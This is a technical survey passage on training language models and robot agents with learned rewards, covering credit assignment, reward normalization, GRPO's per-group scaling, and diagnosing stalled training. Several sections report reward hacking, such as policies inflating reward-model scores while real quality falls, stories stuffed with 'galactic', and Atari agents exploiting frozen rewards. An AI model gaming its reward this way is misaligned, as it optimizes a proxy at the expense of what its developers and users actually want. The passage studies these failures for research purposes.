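Answer quality also improved in comparisons judged by a language model. The full method won about 53% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 36.5%. It won 54.5% and lost 35.4% against the method that only used sentences, and won about 49% and lost 41.6% against the one that only used tokens. The token-only method therefore seems to have produced a better final policy than the sentence-only method, although the sentence-only method had a steadier start.

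Like Verma and Metcalf's method, S2T-RLHF gives every part of an answer a positive share of the answer's score. If an answer scores above average, all its sentences become more likely, including any false ones, and the method can only change how much more likely each one becomes.

### Treating the answer as one action

*Back to Basics* (2024) takes the opposite view. Since the reward arrives only when the answer is complete, the paper treats the whole answer y to a prompt x as a single action and uses REINFORCE, with the update

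$$(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The baseline b can be as simple as the average of all rewards so far. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token gets the same credit. This makes the updates noisy, but they are still correct on average, because a token that doesn't matter appears equally often in answers that score well and in answers that score badly for other reasons.

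Not knowing which choice earned the reward can make learning much slower. Suppose an answer consists of 100 independent choices, each between two equally likely tokens and each with its own parameter. Only one choice matters, and it determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. With a baseline of 0.5, every answer moves that choice's parameter by 0.25 in the right direction and each of the other 99 by 0.25 in a random direction. Averaging the updates over 99 answers reduces the combined noise to the size of the useful part. With perfect credit, only the parameter that matters would move, so one answer would be enough.

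But a trained language model usually puts almost all the probability on one option for most of its tokens. If each of the 99 irrelevant choices has one option with a probability of 0.99, their noise falls by a factor of 25, and four answers are enough. This may be why equal credit works as well as it does for language models, and why it would work less well for a policy that starts out acting at random.

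Later results partly support the simple approach. In the *HelpSteer2-Preference* experiments, REINFORCE did much better than PPO with the same reward model, although it sampled more answers per prompt. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) makes a theoretical case for the simple approach on tasks where a program checks the final answer. It compares these tasks to a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which each choice brings an immediate reward and has no later consequences. In bandit theory, one sampled answer per round can be enough to learn the best policy, although a language model has far more possible actions than the usual bandit. Chen and colleagues compared their method with PPO and two other ways of dividing the score, but not with REINFORCE, so their results don't show whether dividing the score is better than treating the answer as one action.

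The length of the answers probably matters. Assmus and colleagues also trained a language model to write less toxic text. Their method, SP3O, compares single sentences, while the pairwise method it builds on, by Wu and colleagues, compares whole continuations. The two did about equally well with continuations of up to 64 tokens. When the limit was raised to 128 or 256 tokens, SP3O reduced toxicity faster than it had at 64, while the methods that compared whole continuations became slower.

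## Normalizing the learned reward

A reward model can rank every behavior correctly whether its outputs are around 50 or around −3, and whether they differ by 0.01 or by 10. Engineers usually adjust these outputs before the agent trains on them, a step called *normalization*. It can use statistics from many steps of behavior, several answers to one prompt, or a single reference answer. The choice of data determines which ambiguities it can remove.

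### Setting the mean and standard deviation

The simplest procedure computes the mean m and standard deviation s of the model's outputs over some collected data. It then replaces each output r with

$$r' = d\,\frac{r-m}{s},$$

where d is the standard deviation that the engineer wants. If m = 3, s = 2 and d = 1, an output of 7 becomes 2.

Christiano and colleagues gave the learned reward a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, because comparisons don't determine where the rewards are centered. They also fitted several reward models to different random samples of the comparisons, normalized each one separately and averaged the results. Normalizing before averaging keeps a model with large outputs from dominating the average. Suppose one model gives two steps rewards of 10 and 0, while three others give them 0 and 1. The plain averages are 2.5 and 0.75, so the first step scores higher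 because of a single model. After separate normalization, every model has the same influence and the second step has the higher average.

The learned reward's position can also drift while the agent trains. In *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons*, a short demonstration for the imitation software library, an agent tries to swing up a pendulum while the reward model trains on more and more comparisons. Between the first round and the next, the average learned return per episode fell from 70.9 to 54.5, while the target return stayed at about −1,320. The agent had hardly changed, so most of the drop probably came from refitting the reward model. If a value network had learned to predict 70.9, its predictions would now be about 16 too high, and ordinary actions would seem worse than expected until it adjusted. Resetting the mean after each refit removes most of this kind of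 jump.

Ibarz and colleagues reset the learned reward's mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 0.05 every 100,000 agent steps, computing both over all the clips labeled so far. They chose 0.05 by experiment and found it important for stability, since deep reinforcement learning is "very sensitive to the reward scale". The agent's stored experience contains no rewards, and the system computes them with the current reward model whenever it reuses an old step, so a reset applies to old experience immediately. But the agent's estimates of future returns still reflect the old scale.

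The labeled clips include the agent's early, clumsy behavior. A much better policy may get rewards that average well above 0 and vary much less than 0.05, so the procedure doesn't guarantee any particular mean or spread for the agent's current behavior. The labels are also equally consistent with any other mean. When the agent can affect the length of an episode, the choice of mean can change the best policy, as it did for the agent that lingered short of its goal.

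### Where the scale enters training

Multiplying every reward by 10 also multiplies the advantages and the policy gradient by 10. With plain gradient ascent, this is the same as multiplying the learning rate by 10. The optimizer Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, which cancels a constant factor. But if a refit makes the rewards ten times larger, the updates will be too large until the running estimate adjusts.

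Reward scale matters even with Adam if the objective contains another term of fixed size, such as an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, because that term becomes relatively stronger when the rewards shrink. Ibarz and colleagues used a similar term to make their agent imitate the demonstrations. It required the estimated return of an expert's action to exceed that of any other action by a fixed margin. The smaller the rewards, the more this margin dominates, so some of the sensitivity they observed may be specific to their algorithm.

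Value estimation is another source of sensitivity. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.05 at every step adds up to a return of 5, while a reward of 1 adds up to 100. A value network that starts out predicting roughly 0 has much further to go in the second case, and the advantage estimates are wrong until it gets there. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, suggest that this causes a chain of problems in PPO: large rewards make returns vary more, the value network fits them poorly, the advantages become unstable, and the policy updates become too aggressive. (The "shaping" in their title means transforming the reward model's output, not potential shaping.)

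Fu and colleagues also clip the gradient, shrinking it to a norm of 5 whenever its norm is larger. A gradient with a norm of 3 passes unchanged, but if the rewards were ten times larger, its norm would be cut from 30 to 5. A few prompts with very large rewards can make up most of the clipped gradient, so the others have little effect on the update. PPO's own clipping instead removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% in one round, a limit that doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.

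Shifting and scaling can't change the relative spacing of the rewards. For any three of them, the ratio

$$\frac{r_2-r_1}{r_3-r_1}$$

stays the same if we multiply all three by a positive constant and add another constant. In the earlier example with three outputs, training started much more slowly with rewards of 0, 0.01 and 1 than with 0, 0.5 and 1. The ratio is 0.01 for the first set and 0.5 for the second, so normalization of this kind can't turn one into the other.

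### Centering rewards for each prompt

For language models, comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for every prompt, and subtracting one overall mean can't remove them all. Instead, an engineer can score a *reference answer* to the same prompt and subtract its reward:

$$r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}).$$

Subtracting the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt exactly cancels any term that depends only on the prompt. The reference can be an answer from the starting model or a fixed text, such as a polite refusal.

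Centering the reward may not improve training. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) found in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that centering alone did not change PPO's results. Removing prompt-only terms doesn't change the best policy, but it could have made learning easier. Since it didn't, PPO's value network was probably already predicting the offsets well enough in their setup.

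Another approach is to fix the offset while fitting the reward model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add a small penalty for each pair:

$$\eta\,\left(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\right)^2,$$

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the other one and η is a small constant. Rewards of 6 and 4 add 100η to the loss, while rewards of 1 and −1 have the same gap and add nothing. Rewards of 10 and −10 add nothing either, so the penalty fixes the position without limiting the scale.

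Eisenstein and colleagues needed this because they combined several reward models, sometimes by taking the median. Suppose two models prefer answer A to answer B and a third prefers B:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer A, model 1 shifted by 100 | 101 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer B, model 1 shifted by 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

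The shift doesn't change any model's preference, but it turns a majority for A into a tie. Eisenstein and colleagues note that models fitted to scores for individual answers don't have this problem.

The penalty can slightly distort the spacing between rewards if an answer appears in several pairs. If A beats B and B beats C, the rewards in both pairs can sum to zero only if A and C have the same reward. This is one reason to keep η small.

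Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, instead penalize the square of the average reward over a batch of pairs. They argue that this restrains extreme rewards because the penalty's gradient is proportional to each answer's own reward. But differentiating their formula gives a gradient that is the same for every reward in the batch and proportional to the batch average. Over many random batches, the penalty does discourage the midpoints of different pairs from spreading out, but it doesn't directly limit the gap between the two rewards in a pair.

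The penalty changed what the reward model learned. Hong and colleagues compared an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model with ones they trained with the penalty on the same dataset. On the benchmark RM-Bench, the strongest penalty raised accuracy on pairs with subtle differences from 47.8% to 55.7%, but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy stayed at 70%.

They then trained one policy on the existing model and another on a model with a weaker penalty. The second policy's answers were 39% shorter, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of user requests, was 9.02%, compared with 8.41% for the first. In a separate experiment with a known target reward, the target reward kept rising when the penalty was used but leveled off in the second half of training when it wasn't.

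The penalty must have produced these improvements by changing how the reward model ranks or spaces the answers to a prompt. Removing offsets that depend only on the prompt can't explain them, because Hong and colleagues trained the policies with RLOO, which already cancels those offsets by subtracting the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt.

Hong and colleagues also tried normalizing inside the loss, by dividing the gap between two rewards by √(r(x,y⁺)² + r(x,y⁻)²). This did worse than the ordinary loss in every test. The divided gap can't exceed √2, so the model can't predict a preference with more than about 80% probability. Adding the same constant to both rewards also changes the divided gap. Rewards of 1 and 0 give a divided gap of 1, while rewards of 101 and 100 give 0.007.

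The undetermined offset causes problems even without a separate reward model. In Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a policy directly on comparisons, the loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. Both probabilities can therefore fall while the probability of some answer outside the dataset rises. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that keeps the pair's combined probability near its starting value, after adjusting for length. This raised one 8-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval 2.0 scores by more than 20% in relative terms.

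### Bounded rewards

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the judge prefers one answer to a reference 99% of the time and a second answer 99.9% of the time, the second answer's reward is 2.31 higher. With β = 1, the best policy under a KL penalty then multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the second answer rather than the first by about ten. Wang and colleagues object that a person would hardly notice the difference between the answers if the reference is already good, and that a reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

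They derive a different reward from the aim of sampling good answers. Suppose an answer counts as good if the judge prefers it to the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where σ is the logistic function. The desired policy multiplies each answer's original probability by its probability of being good, and then rescales so that the total is 1. The best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1 multiplies the original probability by eᵘ, where u is the reward used for training. The two policies are the same if

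$$u = \log\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}).$$

This *log-sigmoid* reward rises almost one for one with r when r is far below the reference, and levels off at 0 when r is far above it. In the example, the second answer's relative probability now rises by a factor of only 0.999/0.99 ≈ 1.01.

The choice of reference determines where the reward levels off. To make a model more helpful, Wang and colleagues scored 64 answers from the starting model for each training prompt. They used these scores to train a predictor of the 85th percentile for any prompt, and used the predicted value as the reference. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference.

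They trained policies with PPO at several strengths of the KL penalty and compared them at equal distances from the starting model. Policies trained on the log-sigmoid reward had higher win rates at every distance than those trained on the raw reward. These policies also produced fewer answers with very low or very high rewards and relied less on shortcuts such as writing everything as a list. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference gave worse results than the raw reward. This makes sense, because an offset of +10 that depends only on the prompt puts nearly every answer to that prompt on the flat part of the curve.

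Fu and colleagues use the probability itself as the reward:

$$\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}).$$

This *preference-as-reward* lies between 0 and 1. They average it over ten reference answers by default, but found that one was enough. The curve is steepest when the answer scores the same as the reference, which is roughly where the policy starts. When they moved the steep part to higher rewards, using σ(3(r − r_ref − 3)), the win rate rose more slowly at first. At r = r_ref, the slope of that curve is nearly 700 times smaller than the original's, so the transformation itself made the reward flatter around the starting policy.

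They compared several transformations by training a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO for one epoch. The win rates in the table are adjusted for length and measured against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, and MT-Bench is a test of conversation.

| Reward used for training | Win rate, % | Average answer length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50 | 899 | 4.6 |
| Raw reward | 0.1 | 2,008 | 1.9 |
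| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03 | 3,183 | 1.5 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0 | 3,096 | 1.3 |
| Running minimum and maximum mapped to 0 and 1 | 67.0 | 1,159 | 4.9 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 1,556 | 4.8 |
| Preference-as-reward | 70.8 | 1,207 | 5.1 |

Two of the transformations, standardizing the rewards and mapping them to the range from 0 to 1, only shift and scale the rewards. At any moment they leave the relative spacing unchanged, yet one of the resulting policies almost never won and the other won two-thirds of the time. The difference in scale probably explains this. If the rewards cover a range of eight standard deviations, mapping them to the range from 0 to 1 makes them eight times smaller than standardizing does. With the same KL coefficient, 0.005, the penalty is then effectively eight times stronger. Fu and colleagues also found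 that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 on the raw reward improved the win rate. A fairer comparison would tune the coefficient separately for each transformation, or compare policies at equal distances, as Wang and colleagues did.

Clipping probably failed because its limits moved. As the policy finds answers with higher rewards, the running mean rises, which raises the upper limit. A fixed ceiling on the reward did help in a separate test.

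Most of these failures came from exploiting the reward model, since the raw reward kept rising while the win rate fell. The results with larger models are more relevant to optimization difficulty. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on a dataset of helpful conversations, using PPO with the raw reward, first exploited the reward model and then broke down completely. After about 2,600 steps, even the raw reward collapsed. Training on preference-as-reward stayed stable. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model followed a similar pattern, while a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved steadily under both rewards.

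The transformation made less difference with GRPO, which has no value network. This supports the view that large rewards cause trouble mainly through value estimation. Fu and colleagues also prove that the variance of the return is at most 1/(1−γ)² if every reward is between −1 and 1, but with their γ of 0.999 this limit is a million. A stronger argument is that the transformed reward arrives only once per answer and can't exceed 1. The main benefit of the transformation is that the policy stays good for longer. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the best point in training was not much better than with the raw reward.

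A nonlinear transformation can change which policy has the highest average reward. Suppose one policy always gives answers with a reward 2 above the reference, while another gives answers 0 and 5 above it equally often. The second policy has the higher average raw reward, 2.5 against 2. Under preference-as-reward, the first has the higher average, 0.88 against 0.75. A policy free to choose any answer would pick the one at 5 under both rewards, because the transformation keeps the answers in the same order. The transformation matters when a KL penalty or the network's limits prevent the policy from always giving the best answer. The change in ranking isn't necessarily a mistake, since the gap of 5 reflects how consistently the judge prefers an answer, not how much better the answer is.

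### Normalizing within a group of answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, normalizes the rewards separately for each prompt. It samples a group of answers, computes the mean and standard deviation of their rewards, and uses

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

as the advantage of answer i. This removes any prompt-only term and gives every prompt the same scale. No value network has to learn either of them.

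Suppose a reward model scores four answers 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52. The mean is 0.505 and the standard deviation is 0.0087, so the advantages are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. Scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, and they give the same advantages.

If the fourth answer is better and the reward model just gives small gaps, normalization restores a signal that would otherwise barely affect training. It would have fully restored the flattened target of Razin and colleagues, because all the rewards for an affected prompt had shrunk by the same factor. But if the four answers are equally good and 0.02 is just the model's error, normalization pushes the policy just as strongly toward an arbitrary answer.

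The problem is worse with a learned reward than with a program that checks answers. If the program gives four answers the same score, the standard deviation of the scores is zero, and the algorithm skips the group or gives it no weight. A reward model almost never gives four different answers exactly the same reward, so even a group of equally good answers produces a full-sized update.

Adding a constant to the standard deviation helps distinguish the two cases. With a constant of 0.01, the fourth answer's advantage falls from 1.73 to 0.80 in the first group, but only to 1.69 in the second. The right constant depends on how large the reward model's errors are, which the engineer has to measure.

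*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* uses a different safeguard for its Bradley–Terry scores. It standardizes the scores of runs that attempted the same task and had the same outcome, shrinks standardized scores near zero, and then centers and bounds the results. The shrinking suppresses small differences within a group. But it comes after standardization, so the fourth score in either example would enter that step as 1.73, whether it reflected a real difference or an enlarged error.

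### The dispute over dividing by the standard deviation

Researchers broadly agree on subtracting the group's mean, but not on dividing by its standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object that the division gives too much weight to very easy or very hard questions, because nearly all the answers to them get the same score. Normalizing over a whole batch avoids this by dividing the rewards for every question by the same number. Their version of the algorithm, Dr. GRPO, leaves out both the division by the group's standard deviation and a division by answer length, so its good results don't show how much each change contributed.

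For rewards of 0 and 1, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out exactly what the division changes. Let p be the probability that the policy solves a problem. With large groups, Dr. GRPO maximizes the average of p, while GRPO maximizes the average of

$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p}.$$

The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01 or 0.99. Suppose the policy can improve either from 50% to 60% on one problem or from 1% to 6% on another. The first option adds more to the average success rate, but it raises GRPO's objective by 0.20, compared with 0.29 for the second. The division is therefore another nonlinear change to what the policy maximizes, even though it only shifts and scales the rewards within each group.

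Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that the division sets a suitable step size for each prompt. They prove that the curvature of a prompt's expected reward is at most proportional to the prompt's reward variance. Where the variance is low, the gradient changes slowly, so a larger step is safe.

Under the theorem's assumptions, the division multiplies the upper limit on the remaining gradient after a given number of steps by 2.5 times the average standard deviation. This lowers the limit if the average is below 0.4, which for a single problem means a success rate below 20% or above 80%. However, a smaller upper limit doesn't prove that training is faster. The theorem also assumes one correct answer per problem, no interference between problems, and exact gradients, which leave no sampling noise for the division to enlarge.

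In their experiments on mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters did better with per-prompt division than with batch-wide division or no division. The advantage appeared in the middle of training, when the variance differed most between prompts. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the three versions were statistically indistinguishable.

Other tests mostly favor leaving the division out or find little difference. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that the division generally lowered final performance on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining numbers to reach a target. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) found that removing it gave an average improvement of 0.06 on a measure of how faithfully a model expresses its uncertainty.

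*Part I* (2025), a study of common techniques for training reasoning models, helps reconcile these results. On easy data, where almost all rewards were the same, dividing by the tiny standard deviation made the updates too large, and removing the division made training more stable. Performance was about the same with or without the division on data where the standard deviation stayed high.

Dividing also doesn't correct errors in the group's mean. Suppose the policy solves a problem 5% of the time and the algorithm samples four answers. Any group with a correct answer has an average of at least 0.25, so that answer is at most 0.75 above the group's average, though it is 0.95 above the policy's true average. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the division rescales this bias without removing it.

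Most of this evidence comes from tasks where a program checks the answer. In those tasks, a low standard deviation means that the problem is very easy or very hard for the policy. With a reward model, it can also mean that the answers are equally good or that the model doesn't distinguish between them. Both are further reasons not to enlarge the differences.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, train a 35-billion-parameter model on Bradley–Terry rewards without the division, though they don't test the alternative. Subtracting the group mean didn't prevent exploitation. In both counseling and creative writing, the learned reward kept rising while scores on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic". If a reward model gives such stories the highest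 scores, they will still rank highest after the scores are shifted or multiplied by a positive number.

### Two prompts under each procedure

Suppose a reward model assigns rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 7 to four answers to one prompt. It assigns 100, 100.1, 100.2 and 100.7 to four answers to another prompt. These are the first four rewards divided by 10 and then increased by 100, so their relative spacing is the same. The second answer to each prompt serves as the reference.

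| Procedure | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation of all eight | −1.05, −1.03, −1.01, −0.91 | 0.99, 1.00, 1.00, 1.01 |
| Subtracting the reference | −1, 0, 1, 6 | −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.6 |
| Preference-as-reward | 0.27, 0.50, 0.73, 1.00 | 0.48, 0.50, 0.52, 0.65 |
| Group mean and standard deviation | −0.93, −0.56, −0.19, 1.67 | −0.93, −0.56, −0.19, 1.67 |

The mean and standard deviation of all eight rewards mostly reflect the difference between the prompts, which the comparisons never determined. Dividing by that standard deviation leaves almost no difference between answers to the same prompt. For language models, it is therefore better to remove the offsets that depend only on the prompt before setting an overall scale.

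Only preference-as-reward changes the relative spacing, mainly for the first prompt. For that prompt, the gap between the two best answers was five times the gap between the second-best answer and the reference. After the transformation, the two gaps are nearly equal, with the first slightly larger. For the second prompt, the first gap is still almost five times the second, because the logistic curve is nearly straight over such small differences. How much a bounded transformation changes the spacing therefore depends on the scale that the fit happened to produce.

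This transformation also wouldn't fix rewards of 0, 0.01 and 1. It compresses large gaps above the reference but doesn't stretch small ones, so with a reference at 0 the rewards would become 0.50, 0.5025 and 0.73. A steeper curve around the two lower rewards would spread them further apart, but it would also enlarge any error in their difference.

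## Finding out why training on a learned reward stalls

An agent may stop improving because its reward is flat, is noisy, or has its maximum in the wrong place. Stretching the gaps between rewards can help if the reward is flat, but it enlarges the errors in a noisy reward and pushes the agent faster toward a wrong maximum. It therefore makes sense to find the cause before changing anything, starting with the easiest checks.

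### Plot both returns

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, lists six usual causes of failed runs: the data, the reward, the evaluation, the connections between software frameworks, the infrastructure and the configuration. The training algorithm isn't on the list. If the reward never moves and there is no error message, the problem is probably in the connections between frameworks, according to the guide. A quick test is to replace the reward model with a trivial reward, such as one for short answers. If the policy can't learn that either, the reward model isn't the problem.

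The next step is to plot the learned return and the target return over training. The learned return should come from the reward model's raw outputs, because GRPO's normalized rewards average zero in every group no matter how much the policy improves. The same saved reward model should score every checkpoint, since refitting it can shift the whole curve. If the labels came from people, there is no target return to plot, but judges can compare the agent's new behavior with its earlier behavior.

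- If the learned return never rises, the landscape is probably flat or noisy. Reward variance near zero under the current policy points to a flat one.
- If the learned return rises while the target return falls, the learned reward has its maximum in the wrong place.
- If both returns rise and then level off, the agent may be stuck, or it may have reached the maximum of a wrong reward.

### Score a good policy with the learned reward

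We can tell whether the agent is stuck or the reward is wrong by calculating the learned return of a policy known to be better than the agent's. If the better policy gets a higher learned return than the stalled agent, the agent has failed to optimize the reward. If it gets a lower one, the reward is wrong, and more training on it won't help. The better policy can come from demonstrations or, in an experiment, from training on the target reward.

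Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used this test on three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They fitted each reward model to 52,326 comparisons generated by a program, trained one group of agents on the learned reward and another on the target reward, and scored both groups with the learned reward.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Learned return, agents trained on learned reward | Learned return, agents trained on target | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on target |
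|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a point | 96.6% | 45.0 | 3.4 | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 277.2 | 124.0 | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 16.6 | 10.3 | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the agents that failed. These agents had optimized it well, so their failure was not due to difficult optimization. A plot of the target return alone would look much the same in either case.

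The reward models had learned features that correlated with good behavior in the data but didn't cause it, a problem called *causal confusion*. In the feeding task, the robot nearly always approached the person's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward reducing the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. The signed distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the agent moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, fast rotation was slightly correlated with reward in the data, and the agent learned to spin.

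Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching agents, but removing relevant ones severely hurt performance. When the feeding reward model's inputs left out the food, success fell from 97% to 4%, because the agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the target reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so information about the food was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

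High accuracy on held-out comparisons didn't reveal any of this, since those comparisons came from the same kind of behavior as the training data. With noisy labels, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5%. Tien and colleagues also found that label noise brought the learned reward closer to the target in EPIC distance on steps in the training data, but moved it further away on steps the trained agent took.

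Newer results for language models are consistent with this. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models on each of 13 reward models, with three runs per combination. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in target reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy predicted the gain somewhat better when they ignored ranking errors in which every worse answer still scored below the policy's average, because training makes such answers less likely anyway. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends testing how well a reward model picks the best of the policy's own samples. In its experiments, retraining the reward model on checked outputs from the policy made it better at choosing image captions, even though its benchmark accuracy fell.

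### Stuck at a mediocre output

If the better policy does get a higher learned return, the agent may have settled on behavior that is better than average but far from the best. In a softmax policy, the gradient for each output's parameter is proportional to that output's probability times its advantage, so a common, fairly good output can gain probability at the expense of a rare, excellent one.

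Shang and colleagues demonstrated this with a reward of 1 for the best output, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for all the others. Suppose the mediocre output starts with a probability of 0.1 and the best one with 0.001. The average reward is about −0.82, so the mediocre output has an advantage of 1.62 and the best one 1.82, but the mediocre output's parameter initially grows about 89 times faster. In their simulations, the policy moved almost all its probability to the mediocre output and stayed there for a long time, even with exact gradients. Changing that output's reward from 0.8 to −1 made the ranking incorrect but the reward easier to optimize, and the policy moved directly to the best output.

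They found the same pattern when they trained a language model to satisfy two constraints at once. If one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each could teach the model only the easier one. Rewarding the model only when it satisfied both then worked better, provided that it occasionally did so by chance. A reward model can create the same trap by giving a bad answer a middling score. Reading the stalled policy's outputs can help reveal this, because a trapped policy gives nearly the same kind of output every time.

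### Noise that normalization leaves in place

A learned reward can have a sensible mean and standard deviation and still be noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as a true value plus an error. Normalization scales both by the same factor, so it can't change how large the errors are relative to the differences between true values.

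A learned reward can differ between states or answers that should get the same reward. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models that reverse their ranking of two answers after a change that preserves the meaning. One way to test for this is to paraphrase an answer, or move a robot's joints by a tiny amount, and measure how much the reward changes. If it changes as much as it does between good and bad actions, the agent will have trouble telling good actions from bad ones. Sampling the same state more often doesn't help, because the reward model makes the same error each time.

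One remedy is a penalty on sudden changes in reward. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) adds the average squared difference between the rewards of consecutive steps to the loss. In the earlier corridor with alternating rewards, 2, 0, 2 and 0 would have a penalty of 4, while 1, 1, 1 and 1 would have none. Two-step comparisons couldn't distinguish those two sets of rewards, but the penalty favors the right one. It would also smooth out a reward that should change suddenly, such as a single reward for reaching a goal.

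Averaging several reward models also reduces noise. If each model's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the error of the average of n models has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

Averaging five models reduces the variance to 20% of its original value if their errors are independent, but only to 60% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Adding more models can't bring it below ρσ², the correlation times the original variance. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on a larger ensemble brings the policy closer to the one that the ensemble's average reward would produce, including any bias that all its members share. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles work better under optimization if their members come from different pretraining runs rather than only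 different fine-tuning runs, but all the members still share some failures.

A reward that changes during training causes another kind of noise, because each refit makes the value network's predictions wrong. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a language model changed the weights of a shaping reward after every episode. The shaping reward was only about 5% as large as the main reward, but the paper attributes the failure of training to these constant changes. Engineers can reduce the problem by recomputing the rewards of all stored experience after each refit, as in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (2026).

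The reward model gives arbitrary values to behavior that nobody compared. We can look for this problem, and for the effects of a changing reward, by freezing the reward model and training a new agent on it.

### Freeze the reward and train a new agent

If a new agent does better than the original on the frozen reward, the changes to the reward during training were probably part of the problem. If it does worse, the reward model may have worked only for the behavior the original agent happened to go through.

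In the frozen-reward test by Ibarz and colleagues, the new agents did not do significantly better than the original agents in any of the nine Atari games, so the changing reward was probably not limiting the original agents. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents exploited the reward and played much worse, so these games are cases of a wrong optimum.

The reward models matched the game score more closely over 1,000 steps than over 25. The researchers think this made them exploitable, because an agent can take advantage of a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment. While labeling continued, judges could mark such behavior as bad as soon as it became common, and drops in score were temporary. Exploitation persisted only when the reward was frozen.

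In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues investigated what makes retraining fail. In HalfCheetah, they collected 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds but varied how long the agent trained between rounds. For each setting, they fitted ten reward models and trained five new agents on each. Increasing the original agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps raised its target return but lowered the new agents' target return.

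The researchers' explanation is that an agent that trains longer between rounds soon runs well, so most of the clips show good running. The reward model then has few comparisons of the clumsy movements that a new agent starts with. This fits the composition of the datasets, but the researchers didn't test it by adding clumsy clips to the comparisons. The published curves show only the target return, so we can't tell whether the new agents failed to optimize the learned reward or optimized it and learned the wrong behavior. Poor reward scaling is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers normalized the reward during retraining.

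A smaller experiment separates those possibilities. The agent was in a 20-by-20 grid with two rooms and was rewarded for staying in the inner one. Because the original agents spent most of their time there, the comparisons included little of the outer room, and single reward models sometimes gave high rewards to places in it. Some policies retrained on a single model did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. Using an ensemble of five reward models hardly changed the original agents' performance, but every retrained policy then did at least as well as its original.

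McKinney and colleagues calculated the retrained policies directly in the grid instead of training them by trial and error, so the failures the ensemble removed were caused by a wrong optimum. The ensemble may also make learning easier by reducing noise, but this experiment doesn't test that. In an even simpler grid with a single room, longer training between rounds caused no comparable failures.

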